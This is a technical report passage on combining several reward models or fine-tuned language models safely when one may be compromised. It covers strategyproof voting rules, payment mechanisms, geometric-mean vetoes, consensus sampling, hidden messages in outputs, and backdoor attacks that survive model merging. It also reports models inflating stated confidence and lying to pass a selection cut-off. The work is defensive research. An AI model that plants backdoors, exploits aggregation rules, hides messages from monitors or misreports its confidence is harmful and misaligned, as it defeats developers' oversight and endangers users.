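If all three honesty models score T at 0.8, T may be an honest response, or all three may overrate it by 0.6. Taking the median doesn't help, because an error common to all three shifts the median by the same amount. Only outside evidence, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, can distinguish the two cases.

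In tests, several reward models still did slightly better than one. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Using all five instead of one raised the share of correct choices by about 3 percentage points and clearly reduced how much the scores overrated the chosen answer. None of five other rules, including taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement, measurably improved on the mean score. The test did not include a median or a compromised model. Only 3% of the candidate answers were correct, but picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have solved about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean solved 10%, so a better rule had plenty of room to improve on it.

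When the honest copies make correlated errors, their scores are closer together, which tightens the bound and leaves a compromised copy less room. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average gap between two honest copies is 0.11 when their errors are independent and 0.04 when the correlation is 0.9. The bound measures how well the system resists one compromised copy, but not whether the honest copies are right.

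The bound requires that the adversary can't compromise two copies at once. If each of three copies has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 0.7%. If there is also a 2% chance that a shared source, such as poisoned training data or a tampered base model, compromises all three, the risk rises to 2.7%, and adding more copies can't bring it below 2%. Training the copies on separate data and starting from different base models therefore helps more than adding a fourth or fifth copy from the same source.

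## Objectives that exaggerate to get their way

So far, this report has mostly considered an adversary who wants a particular response, even if it harms the objective they are impersonating. A reward model can also come from a group that sincerely wants what the model measures and overstates its scores to get more of it.

Suppose a group that cares only about honesty supplies the honesty model in the four-response example. With true scores, equal weights and β = 0.1, the policy's average honesty is 0.76. If the group instead scores C at 1 and the other three responses at 0, C's probability rises from 38% to 89%. Average honesty then rises to 0.88, and average helpfulness falls from 0.70 to 0.53. The group would never promote T, because it rates T lowest.

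A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can ever gain by misreporting. Let F be the rule, r_i participant i's true scores, and u_i(π) the average of r_i under the policy π. The rule is strategyproof if

u_i(F(r_i, others' reports)) ≥ u_i(F(r′, others' reports))

for every participant, every false report r′ and everything the others might report. A rule is *ε-strategyproof* if lying can gain at most ε.

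Strategyproofness removes the reason to lie, but it does not limit how much influence one objective has. A rule that always follows the honesty model is strategyproof, because truthful scores already lead it to select that model's top-scoring response. Anyone who compromises the model then controls which response is chosen. An adversary who wants only T can score T at 1 and the rest at 0 without lying.

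### Labellers as voters

The people who label comparisons can exaggerate too. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training one reward model on many people's comparisons is a form of voting. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the model ranks responses as the *Borda count* does, by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative.

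If the three objectives in the example are treated as voters and a tie counts as half a win, A and C each win 6.5 of their 9 contests. If the honesty voter ranks A last, below T, A drops to 4.5 wins and C wins outright. So a voter can exaggerate without reporting scores, by moving a strong rival to the bottom of its ranking.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, such as rules that pick the response that beats every other in a majority vote, if one exists. Such rules can make misreporting harder or less often worthwhile, but they cannot rule it out, as a theorem discussed below shows.

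### One labeller against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much damage a single exaggerating labeller can do to methods that estimate each labeller's reward and choose the policy with the highest average. The paper assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, with a limit on the size of the weights.

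Their example needs only two responses, here with small numbers and three labellers:

| Response | Correct information | Product mention | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Useless answer | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

Labeller 1 gives product mentions a weight of 1 and cares about nothing else. Labellers 2 and 3 do the same for correct information. Nobody cares about bullet points, and no weight may exceed 2. If everyone is truthful, the good answer wins 1.98 to 0.01.

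Labeller 1 now claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 2. The useless answer wins by 2.00 to 1.98. The labellers' average true reward falls from 0.66 to 0.003, while labeller 1's own reward rises from 0 to 0.01. Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number lowers the average further, so one lie can destroy a share of the reward arbitrarily close to 100%. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof.

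The lie works because labellers 2 and 3 use only half the weight that the limit allows. If the limit were 1, the useless answer would get 1.00 and lose. In the general version with k labellers, each honest labeller uses 1/(k − 1) of the limit, so the example becomes more contrived as k grows. A limit close to what honest labellers use would prevent the useless answer from winning, but it would not stop the honesty group from replacing A with C, because A and C are nearly tied.

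### The price of strategyproofness

A strategyproof rule would stop both lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such rule in some cases achieves no more than about 1/k of the best possible average reward. With three labellers, that means losing about two thirds of it.

The proof relies on the *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Gibbard (1973, *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. The theorem applies to voting rules that use no chance and under which at least three different candidates can win. Any such rule is either a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always decides, or open to manipulation. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extends the analysis to rules that use chance. Roughly, a rule of this kind that can't be manipulated must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules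 that only ever choose between two fixed candidates.

The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any election and turn each candidate into a response with a feature of its own, so that labellers can score the responses in any way.
2. Turn each voter into a labeller who scores their first choice 1, their second choice slightly less, and the rest close to 0.
3. A strategyproof steering method applied to these scores is also a strategyproof voting rule. By the theorem, it must be a lottery of the kind just described.
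4. Find preferences for which every such lottery does badly.

With three labellers, these preferences are bad enough:

| Response | Labeller 1 | Labeller 2 | Labeller 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Q | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| S | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

S is an excellent compromise, but no dictator would choose it. A lottery could include a rule that always returns S, but the developer has to choose the lottery before seeing anyone's preferences. If there are many possible compromises, any lottery gives at least one of them almost no probability.

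The worst case can be far from the typical one. In our example, a *random dictatorship* picks one of the three objectives at random and returns the response that scores highest on it. A and C tie on harmlessness, so each is returned half the time when that objective is picked. The returned response's equal-weight mean score is 0.73 on average, or 91% of the best possible 0.80.

Random dictatorship also limits a compromised objective's influence to its weight, which a weighted sum cannot do. An objective with a weight of 0.1 determines the output 10% of the time, so compromising it raises T's probability to 10% at most, however extreme its scores are. With equal weights, however, T's probability is 33%, compared with 18% under the clipped mean at β = 0.1.

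The 1/k result depends on three premises that a developer might be able to change. Labellers may have any preferences over the available responses, telling the truth must be their best strategy in every situation, and no money changes hands.

### A median of estimated weights

If participants are choosing a single number and each wants it as close as possible to their own ideal, taking the median of their reports is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting. Suppose the ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The third participant can raise the mean from 0.53 to 1.9 by reporting 5, but the median stays at 0.5. Reporting less than 0.5 would move the median further from 0.9.

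Taking the median of each response's scores is still not strategyproof, because responses compete for probability. In the example, C has the highest median, at 0.9, and A is second at 0.8. A group that cares only about helpfulness prefers A. If it raises its score for A from 0.8 to 1, A's median rises to 0.9 and ties with C's. At β = 0.1, this increases A's probability from 26% to 49%.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore take medians of the weights on features. Their method, the *pessimistic median of maximum likelihood estimates*, works as follows:

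1. For each labeller, find the feature weights that best explain that labeller's comparisons.
2. Around these estimates, construct a set of weights that probably contains the ones the labeller reported. More comparisons make this set smaller.
3. Choose one list of weights from each labeller's set and take the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice gives a set of possible medians.
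4. Score each policy by its lowest average reward over that set.
5. Return the policy with the highest such score.

In the bullet-point example with exact estimates, the median weights are 1 for correct information and 0 for the other two features, and the good answer wins, whether or not labeller 1 lies.

To rule out gains from misreporting in general, they assume that the policy can move each feature independently. This means that the achievable combinations of average feature values form a box, so any achievable level of one feature can be combined with any achievable level of the others. The best policy then maximises every feature with a positive median weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. Each feature becomes a separate choice between two options, to which the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply.

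Suppose a labeller wants more of some feature. If the feature's median weight is positive, the policy already maximises it. If the median is negative, a larger positive report leaves the median unchanged, and a negative report only helps labellers who want less of the feature. Telling the truth is therefore always best when the rule is given the weights directly. When the weights are estimated, an error can flip the sign of a median close to zero, so a small incentive to lie remains.

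With d features and n comparisons per labeller, that incentive is at most about κ√(d/n), up to constants and logarithms, where κ measures how well the labeller's comparisons cover the policies that might result. Four times as many comparisons halve it. If there are k labellers, the loss in average reward compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where the second term also depends on coverage. More comparisons per labeller shrink only the second term. With three labellers, the first may stay large however much data they provide.

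Even with many labellers, the first term relies on the median weight approaching the mean, which happens only if the labellers' weights are spread fairly symmetrically. If 60% of labellers mildly dislike a feature (weight −0.1) and 40% strongly want it (weight 1), the mean is 0.34 but the median stays near −0.1, so the policy minimises a feature it should maximise.

### Can helpfulness and harmlessness move independently?

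We can treat the three qualities in our example as features. A policy reaches the highest helpfulness, 0.9, only by returning B every time, which gives a harmlessness of 0.4. No policy can therefore reach the corner of the box where both are 0.9.

Real prompts have the same problem. The box concerns averages over prompts, and a policy can be both helpful and harmless on most of them. But if even a few prompts ask for something dangerous, no policy can maximize both averages. The reward models that Lee and colleagues tested disagreed about helpfulness and harmlessness on 74% of pairs, which suggests that the missing corner is sometimes large.

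Better training might reduce the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) considers a related trade-off, between these qualities and a model's other capabilities, and argues that the evidence reflects a particular training recipe, type of model and set of tests, not a fundamental limit. The same may be true of much of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, though not of the part that involves dangerous requests.

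Training can also link features that could in principle vary separately. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models trained for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity all came to prefer longer responses. In one version, the change common to all three models had a correlation of 0.53 with differences in length, although the helpfulness reward had a correlation of only 0.02. The paper's explanation is that a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one affects the others.

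The independence assumption is therefore doubtful for helpfulness and harmlessness, though it is more plausible for narrower features such as tone and the use of bullet points.

### Votes without intensity

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues. They prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof voting rule as labellers become *deterministic*, meaning that they always pick the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly.

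They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features and that the model faces the same mix of choices in use as in training. The model's average effect on each person is then the same as if it settled every choice by asking a random labeller. If every labeller is equally likely to label any given comparison, this procedure is a random dictatorship.

The two results are compatible because deterministic choices don't show how strong a preference is, so a labeller can't exaggerate its strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a labeller who prefers a response by 0.5 points picks it 62% of the time. By picking it every time, they can make a mild preference look strong and gain influence. A deterministic labeller already picks the response they prefer every time, however mild the preference.

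The two papers also study different ways of using the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues analyse methods that search for the policy with the highest combined reward, so a small exaggeration can change which policy is chosen. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' result, the trained model chooses between two responses at random, with probabilities that reflect the labels. Optimising a policy hard against the learned reward would change those probabilities, so the result would no longer apply.

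Strategyproofness also doesn't guarantee a good outcome here. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare, which they measure relative to choosing at random. This is worse than 1/k because they put no common limit on how strongly people can care. Suppose one of three people gains 100 from a response and the other two lose 1 each. The random dictatorship does worse than a coin toss because it picks that response only a third of the time.

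They found no such extreme case in four sets of human choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between language-model responses. The strategyproof rule lost a limited share of welfare, although some people did worse than they would have under random choice.

### Payments for influence

Economists often make lying unprofitable by charging for it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, imagine a company that trains one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying. For example, a group whose lowest score is above zero can gain by reporting a lower score for its least favourite response.

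Sun and colleagues extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, charging each group for the loss its participation causes everyone else. In the four-response example, suppose the system returns the response with the highest total score, with no KL penalty. Without the honesty group, it would return A, worth 1.7 to the other two groups.

| Honesty group's report | Winner | Value to the group | Payment | Net |
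|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | A | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| C at 1, the rest at 0 | C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

C is worth only 1.4 to the others, so the group has to pay 0.3 for a gain of 0.2. In tests with Llama-2 7B, where one group wanted harmlessness and another wanted humour, exaggerating also gave a group a model it liked better, but the payment exceeded the gain. For each group, the method requires an extra training run that leaves that group out, unless the company accepts an approximation. It also works only with an objective that is a sum, which excludes max-min rules.

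*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) proposes a mechanism for advertisers who pay to influence a chatbot's replies. The system generates candidate replies and samples one using the same exponential formula as a steered policy. Ordinary VCG payments guarantee truthfulness only if the system finds the exact optimum, which is impractical for language models. The paper uses a different payment formula that makes truthful reporting the best strategy for advertisers, whatever the set of candidates. About 20 candidates were enough in the paper's tests.

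Incentives can also affect how language models report on their own work. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), models raised their stated confidence by 0.218 on average when told that only the most confident would be selected. A standard scoring rule that rewards accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070. In a separate test where models had a tool for calculating their payoffs, two compensation schemes cut the share that passed a cut-off by lying from 75% to about 2% and 1%.

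All of these schemes assume that participants weigh what they gain against what they pay. An adversary who wants to cause damage, or who has a rich sponsor, may not care about the payment. In the example, the adversary could score T at 1 and the rest at 0, and claim that the honesty group has two members. T would then beat A by 2.4 to 1.7. The adversary would have to pay 1.3, but this would not prevent the hijack. If an adversary has poisoned the honesty model without its owner's knowledge, the owner would have to make the payment.

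## Combining models instead of scores

Payments don't deter an adversary who is willing to pay, so the aggregation rule must also limit the damage. The rules discussed so far mostly combine scores, which can take any value unless the system clips them. If each objective is a fine-tuned language model, a system can instead combine the models' probabilities, as multi-objective decoding does, or their parameters, as rewarded soups do. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1 without clipping, but only some ways of averaging them limit a compromised model's influence.

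### One compromised model against two honest ones

Suppose that two honest models give token *a* a probability of 90% and token *b* 10%. The adversary wants *b*, so the compromised model gives *a* a probability of one in a million and *b* the rest. With equal weights, three ways of combining the probabilities give very different results:

| Rule | Value for *a* | Value for *b* | Probability of *b* after rescaling |
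|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 0.009 | 0.215 | 96% |
| Plain average | 0.600 | 0.400 | 40% |
| Median | 0.900 | 0.100 | 10% |

If all three models were honest and agreed, every rule would give *b* 10%.

### The veto in the geometric mean

The geometric mean multiplies the three probabilities and takes the cube root. One factor close to zero makes the product small, however large the others are, so any one model can rule out a token. The compromised model gets *b* chosen by assigning a near-zero probability to *a*, since its probability for *b* can't exceed 1.

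A small weight doesn't prevent this. The log-odds of *b* against *a* are

Σ w_i log(p_i(b)/p_i(a)),

which is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, and these have no lower limit. If the compromised model has a weight of 0.1 and the honest models share the rest, *b* gets 36%. If the compromised model lowers *a* to one in a trillion, *b* gets 69%.

Clipping the rewards used in training doesn't protect against an adversary who supplies the finished model. In the four-response example, a compromised honesty model with clipped scores could raise the probability of T to 18% at β = 0.1. A model file that gives A, B and C a probability of one in a billion each raises it to 89%.

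A *probability floor* limits the veto by raising every probability below some value ε to ε. A model with weight w can then multiply the odds between two tokens by at most (1/ε)^w. In the example, a floor of 0.001 reduces *b* from 96% to 70%, and a floor of 0.01 reduces it to 52%.

Floors this high don't work with a full vocabulary. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and each gets at least 0.01 from every model, the nonsense tokens have a combined value of about 1,000, while *a* and *b* together have less than 1. A floor of one in ten million would avoid this problem, but the attack would still work. A system could instead apply a high floor only to a short list of plausible tokens.

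A floor also weakens legitimate vetoes. If the harmlessness model gives a dangerous token a probability of one in a million and the other two models give it 90%, the geometric mean gives it 4% without a floor and 48% with a floor of 0.01. These numbers are the same as in the attack, so the floor can't block the attacker's veto and keep the legitimate one.

In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a group of five specialised 7-billion-parameter models and tested several ways of combining them on ten benchmarks. One method averaged the models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities), which amounts to taking a geometric mean. Its average performance did not fall, which might suggest that the geometric mean is safe. Yang and colleagues attribute the result to the small weight of each model.

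A weight of one sixth is not enough to stop a determined adversary. If five honest models give *a* 90% and a sixth gives it one in a million, *b* still rises to 62%. The malicious models in the experiment had learned to give wrong or unsafe answers, but not to exploit the averaging rule, so their probabilities were probably less extreme. Logit averaging also did poorly on some benchmarks before the attack, which left little room for its scores to fall. It scored 28% on a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives about 25%, and 19% on a programming test where sending each question to a single model scored 85%.

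### Averaging whole responses or single tokens

Under the plain average, no single model can veto a response. If the compromised model has weight w, the combined distribution is w times its distribution plus a part that it can't affect. Replacing the model can therefore change the probability of any set of responses by at most w. This cap holds without clipping and for every value of β. In the two-token example, the compromised model raises the probability of *b* by 30 percentage points, against a cap of 33.

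The simplest way to average over whole responses is a random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen model writes the entire response.

The cap fails if the system averages the models' probabilities at every token. For example, a compromised model might always insert a malicious link that the honest models would never write. If the system averages three equally weighted models over whole responses, the link appears in a third of responses. If it averages them token by token, the link has a one-in-three chance of appearing at each token, so it appears within ten tokens 98% of the time. Even if the compromised model has a weight of only 1%, the link appears within 200 tokens 87% of the time.

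Longer targets can be harder to reach this way. If the adversary's target is a fixed five-token phrase and the honest models would not generate any of those tokens, the chance of completing it in one attempt is (1/3)⁵, or 0.4%. But language models tend to continue existing text, so the honest models may finish a harmful answer once the compromised model has started it.

A system can average exactly over whole responses while generating one token at a time. At each step, it multiplies each model's original weight by the probability that model gave to the text so far, then rescales the weights to add up to one. In the example with the link, the compromised model's weight drops to zero as soon as an ordinary token appears to which it assigns zero probability. If the link appears first, the honest models' weights drop to zero. The total probability of the link is again one third.

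A cap of one third is still a weak guarantee for a response that honest models almost never give. Averaging also prevents honest models from restraining each other. In the four-response example with no compromised model, the somewhat harmful response B has a probability of 26% under the average, compared with 10% under the geometric mean.

### Consensus sampling

The median gave the best result in the two-token example, but it is hard to apply to whole responses. Rescaling the medians would require summing over every possible response, and nobody knows how to sample efficiently from the resulting distribution. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a practical alternative that sometimes returns no answer.

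The developer chooses a number s of models to rely on, out of k, and a maximum number of rounds R. The developer doesn't need to know which s models are safe. Each round works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write a response y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to y.
3. Let g(y) be the average of the s smallest of these probabilities and f(y) the average of all k. Return y with probability g(y)/f(y).
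4. If the response is rejected, start another round, or abstain after R rounds.

The system is therefore likely to return a response only if enough models could plausibly have written it. For every prompt and every set U of unsafe responses, the theorem says that

P(the output is in U) ≤ R · (average of p_i(U) over the s safest models),

where p_i(U) is the probability that model i gives an unsafe response. Nobody has to define U in advance, and nothing is assumed about the other k − s models. The proof is short:

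1. A round generates y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it returns y with probability g(y).
2. There are at most R rounds, so the probability of returning y is at most R · g(y).
3. Take any s models. Their average probability for y is at least g(y), because g(y) averages the s smallest probabilities.
4. Adding up over all y in U gives the bound for any s models, including the s safest.

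In the two-token example with s = 2, g is 0.45 for *a* and 0.10 for *b*, so one round returns *a* 45% of the time, returns *b* 10% of the time, and abstains the other 45%. The theorem's limit for *b* is also 10%, because the two honest models each give it 10%. With R = 5, *b* rises to 18% and *a* to 80%, while abstention falls to 2%. The theorem's limit for *b* is then 50%, which is quite loose.

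A smaller s is not always safer. With s = 1, g is the lowest of the three probabilities, which is one in a million for *a* and 0.10 for *b*, so the compromised model can again veto *a*. After five rounds, the system returns *b* 41% of the time, almost never returns *a*, and otherwise abstains.

The same paper also shows that if s models are honest, the output has the same distribution as if those models wrote R responses and an adversary who knew all k distributions then chose one of them or abstained. The output can therefore be unsafe only if at least one of the R responses is. If an honest model gives an unsafe response with average probability ε, the chance of an unsafe output is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^R, the same limit as for best-of-n with a compromised reward model.

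This also limits how much secret information a compromised model can put into a response. There are only R + 1 possible choices, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits, or about 2.6 bits when R = 5. The limit is per response, so many responses together can convey more.

Kalai and colleagues tested the method on hidden messages in images. Two sources generated ordinary images from a 7-billion-parameter model, and a third source used the same model to hide a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number one third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on no prompts with four rounds.

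This test was easy because the two honest sources had identical distributions, and the third gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. The theory here predicts abstention rates of about 50% with one round and 6% with four, and the results from this small sample are consistent with that. Even with no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

### The need for overlap

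Consensus sampling protects against unsafe responses whether or not the honest models agree, but it may almost never answer if they don't. Let Δ be the *overlap* of two honest models, which is the sum over all responses of the smaller of their two probabilities. It equals one minus the total variation distance. With three models and s = 2, Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of abstaining is at most

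(1 − Δ/2)^R.

A compromised model can reach this limit by putting all its probability on a response that neither honest model would write. This obstructs the system as much as possible but can't get that response accepted.

Small differences between honest models add up over a long response. Suppose one model gives the token *a* a 90% probability at every step, the other gives it 80%, and they are otherwise identical. Their overlap is at most 36% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, a compromised model could make the system try more than 30,000 responses for an even chance of returning one. Real models adapt to the text already written, so their overlap may shrink more slowly, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it can shrink exponentially with the length of the response.

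They suggest increasing overlap by having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer, or by training all the models to stay close to a common distribution. The method is also better suited to yes-or-no decisions and short factual answers, where there are few ways to express the same content. Running the method one token at a time would increase overlap, but the guarantee would then cover each token separately, and the small risks could add up over a response.

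Models trained for different objectives disagree for a more fundamental reason than style. In the four-response example at β = 0.1, the helpfulness and harmlessness models overlap by only 28%. The table compares the rules when the honesty model is compromised and its probabilities are not clipped.

| Rule | T at most | B, all honest | B at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | almost 100% | 10% | almost 100% |
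| Plain average | 33% | 26% | 57% |
| Median | 0.6% | 5% | 72% |
| Consensus sampling, 1 round | 0.1% | 2% | 36% |
| Consensus sampling, 5 rounds | 0.4% | 5% | 70% |

Consensus sampling blocks T almost completely, because both honest models give it a low probability. It does much worse against B, to which the helpfulness model alone gives 72%. The compromised model also gives B a high probability, so B has majority support, as it does under a median. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees very little because the two lowest probabilities for B average 36%.

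The figures for one round are low, but the system abstains 53% of the time even when all three models are honest, and 86% of the time when the honesty model promotes T. With five rounds, these abstention rates fall to 4% and 47%.

As with scores, using several models for the same objective makes more sense, since honest copies should overlap more. A backdoor would then have to be in more than k − s of the copies to fall outside the theorem's guarantee. This helps only if the copies have different origins. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) mentions evidence that pre-trained models can contain triggers that nobody planted. Copies fine-tuned from such a model might all respond to the same trigger.

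### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, which always returns a response. The new method runs the same R rounds. If it rejects every response, it keeps the min(s, R) responses that were most likely to be accepted. It then returns the one with the largest total probability under the n − s models, out of n, that assign it the highest probability.

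The paper states that the risk is at most n · μ plus a negligible amount, where μ is the honest models' average probability of an unsafe response. Its proof starts from the inequality

P(the output is in U) ≤ R · μ + (1 − Z)^R · ρ.

Here Z is the probability that a single round accepts a response, and ρ is the probability that the final step returns an unsafe one. The first term is at most n · μ only if R is no larger than n. Unless Z is close to 1, the second term becomes negligible only with many rounds. The paper tries to meet both conditions by increasing the number of models in proportion to the number of rounds.

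This doesn't help a developer with three models, who can use at most three rounds. In the two-token example, Z is 0.55, so the system still reaches the final step 9% of the time after three rounds. Adding more models solves the problem only if Z doesn't shrink as a result, but the proof shows only that Z is positive.

The same example shows that the risk can exceed n · μ by more than a negligible amount. With three models and μ = 10%, n · μ is 30%:

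- With one round, the method returns whatever the randomly chosen model wrote, accepted or not. It is then identical to the plain average, and *b* gets 40%.
- With two rounds, *b* gets 32.5%.
- With three rounds, *b* gets 23%, which is within the limit but higher than consensus sampling's 17%.

The final step of Reliable Consensus Sampling is its weak point. With three models and s = 2, n − s is 1, so this step returns whichever of the two kept responses has the highest probability under any single model. The compromised model gives *b* nearly 100% and the honest models give *a* at most 90%, so the method returns *b* if either kept response is *b*. This can happen even if no honest model would write *b*. If the honest models give *b* zero probability and a third token 10%, consensus sampling never returns *b*, but Reliable Consensus Sampling with three rounds returns it 9% of the time.

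In the paper's simulations, the new method appears to be far safer. When fewer than half of the models were unsafe, 83% of its runs returned a response from a safe model, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. But this measure counts an abstention as a failure, and consensus sampling abstained in 72% of runs. The remaining runs are more informative:

| Condition | Response from an unsafe model, consensus sampling | The same, Reliable Consensus Sampling |
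|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | 8% | 17% |
| Unsafe models collude | 16% | 32% |

The new method therefore returned responses from unsafe models about twice as often. It also returned many more responses from safe models, so a developer who can't tolerate abstention might still prefer it. The simulations imitated unsafe models by perturbing the probabilities of real ones. A response from an unsafe model also isn't necessarily harmful.

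### Averaging parameters under attack

Merging the models' parameters instead of their probabilities sets no comparable limit on how much one model can affect the result. A weight of one third divides the changes a model contributes by three, but it doesn't limit how large those changes were or how strongly the merged network responds to them.

The most direct evidence comes from backdoor attacks. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3-8B for three text classification tasks and made one copy malicious. They intended a trigger word to make the merged model output a fixed word on any task. The adversary didn't know the other tasks or the merging method.

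Under *task arithmetic*, which adds a weighted sum of the copies' parameter changes to the original model, the attack worked on 100% of triggered inputs. Under three other merging methods, it worked on 92% to 97%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed on two tasks and fell from 78% to about 75% on the third.

Of three simpler attacks, one failed even before merging. The other two worked on every triggered input before merging, but on at most 0.4% afterwards. Making one attack's parameter changes larger raised its success rate after merging to 100%, but accuracy on one task then fell from 86% to 61% under task arithmetic. An attack designed with merging in mind can survive it, but merging can look like a defence because it almost eliminated two attacks here and was the best of the six defences that Dutta and colleagues tried.

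Yuan and colleagues found that the attack worked well when the malicious model had a share of 0.2 in the merge, but weakened at lower shares. They also found that the attack's success rate stayed at 100% as the number of merged models rose from two to six.

As a defence, rewording the input reduced the attack's success rate to about 40%, while further fine-tuning and pruning had no effect. Checking each output token against a clean reference model blocked the fixed word completely, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 9 to 28 percentage points. A variant of the attack that gave the wrong label instead of a fixed word still worked about 70% of the time against this check.

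### Newer attacks and defences

The *Merge Hijacking* attack does not carry over reliably to longer answers. In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) merged four models for instruction following, mathematics, medicine and multilingual questions. *Merge Hijacking* succeeded 0% of the time, and their own attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. They explain that small changes caused by merging accumulate as a model writes, so an attack has to allow for them in advance.

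A compromised model can also look safe until it is merged. In *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the malicious model alone gave no harmful answers to 120 harmful requests, with or without the trigger. After it was merged with one or two ordinary models, the merged models gave harmful answers to 86% to 96% of triggered requests, across three model families and three merging methods. Without the trigger, the rate stayed below 18%.

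*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect without a trigger, but the attack requires control of both merged models. Models merged from the altered versions gave harmful responses to 72% to 85% of requests, compared with 2% to 24% for models merged from the originals. In two of the three model families, one of the altered models already gave harmful responses to more than 23% of requests before merging, up from 3% or less, so an ordinary safety test might have raised suspicion.

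These attacks make it essential to test the merged model as well as its components. Chen and colleagues tried a detector that checks incoming prompts for signs of a trigger. It did little better than guessing on the malicious model alone, because the trigger had no effect there, but on the merged model it ranked a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one at least 94% of the time. The detector can find a trigger only when a prompt uses it, so it can monitor a running system but can't certify a model beforehand.

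Limiting the size of each model's parameter changes is the closest equivalent to clipping scores. Zhang and colleagues tested three such limits against their backdoor attack. A merge of clean models performed at 123% of the original model's level.

| Limit on parameter changes | Attack success | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 132% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 130% |
| 1.0 | 41% | 123% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 112% |

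Whether this trade-off is prohibitive, as the paper claims, depends on the application. The strictest limit removed the backdoor and still left the merged model better than the original. It was much less effective against an attack that makes the model reveal its hidden instructions, lowering the success rate only from 78% to 66%.

Other defences did worse. Fine-tuning the malicious model on clean data before merging lowered the backdoor's success rate by only one point, and training it to imitate a clean model lowered the rate to 60%. Comparing parameter changes didn't expose the malicious model, because its distance from the others fell within the normal range. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) treats the merged changes as the sum of a clean part and a backdoor part, and tries to counter the backdoor in the network's internal representations of the input.

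### What carries over to models tuned on different rewards

Rewarded soups use the same operation as task arithmetic, with weights that add up to one. A malicious copy could therefore contribute to a soup just as it does to the merged models in these experiments. Training the honest copies with rewards does not by itself limit how much a malicious copy can shift the average.

The success rates may be different in a soup, though, because most of the honest models in these tests were tuned for other tasks, not for anything that would particularly counteract the attack. A copy tuned for harmlessness might directly counteract a harmful target. Zhang and colleagues came close to testing this when they included a model fine-tuned for safety and attacked the merged model's resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

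| Jailbreak prompts | Success with clean models | Success with one malicious model |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the adversary's examples | 1–3% | 54–92% |
| From other sources | 18–36% | 61–72% |

The ranges cover four merging methods. So including one safety model in the merge was not enough to counter the attack, at least when that model came from ordinary fine-tuning on examples. None of these experiments merged copies tuned with separate rewards for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, or varied the merging weights to see how an attack changed the balance between them.
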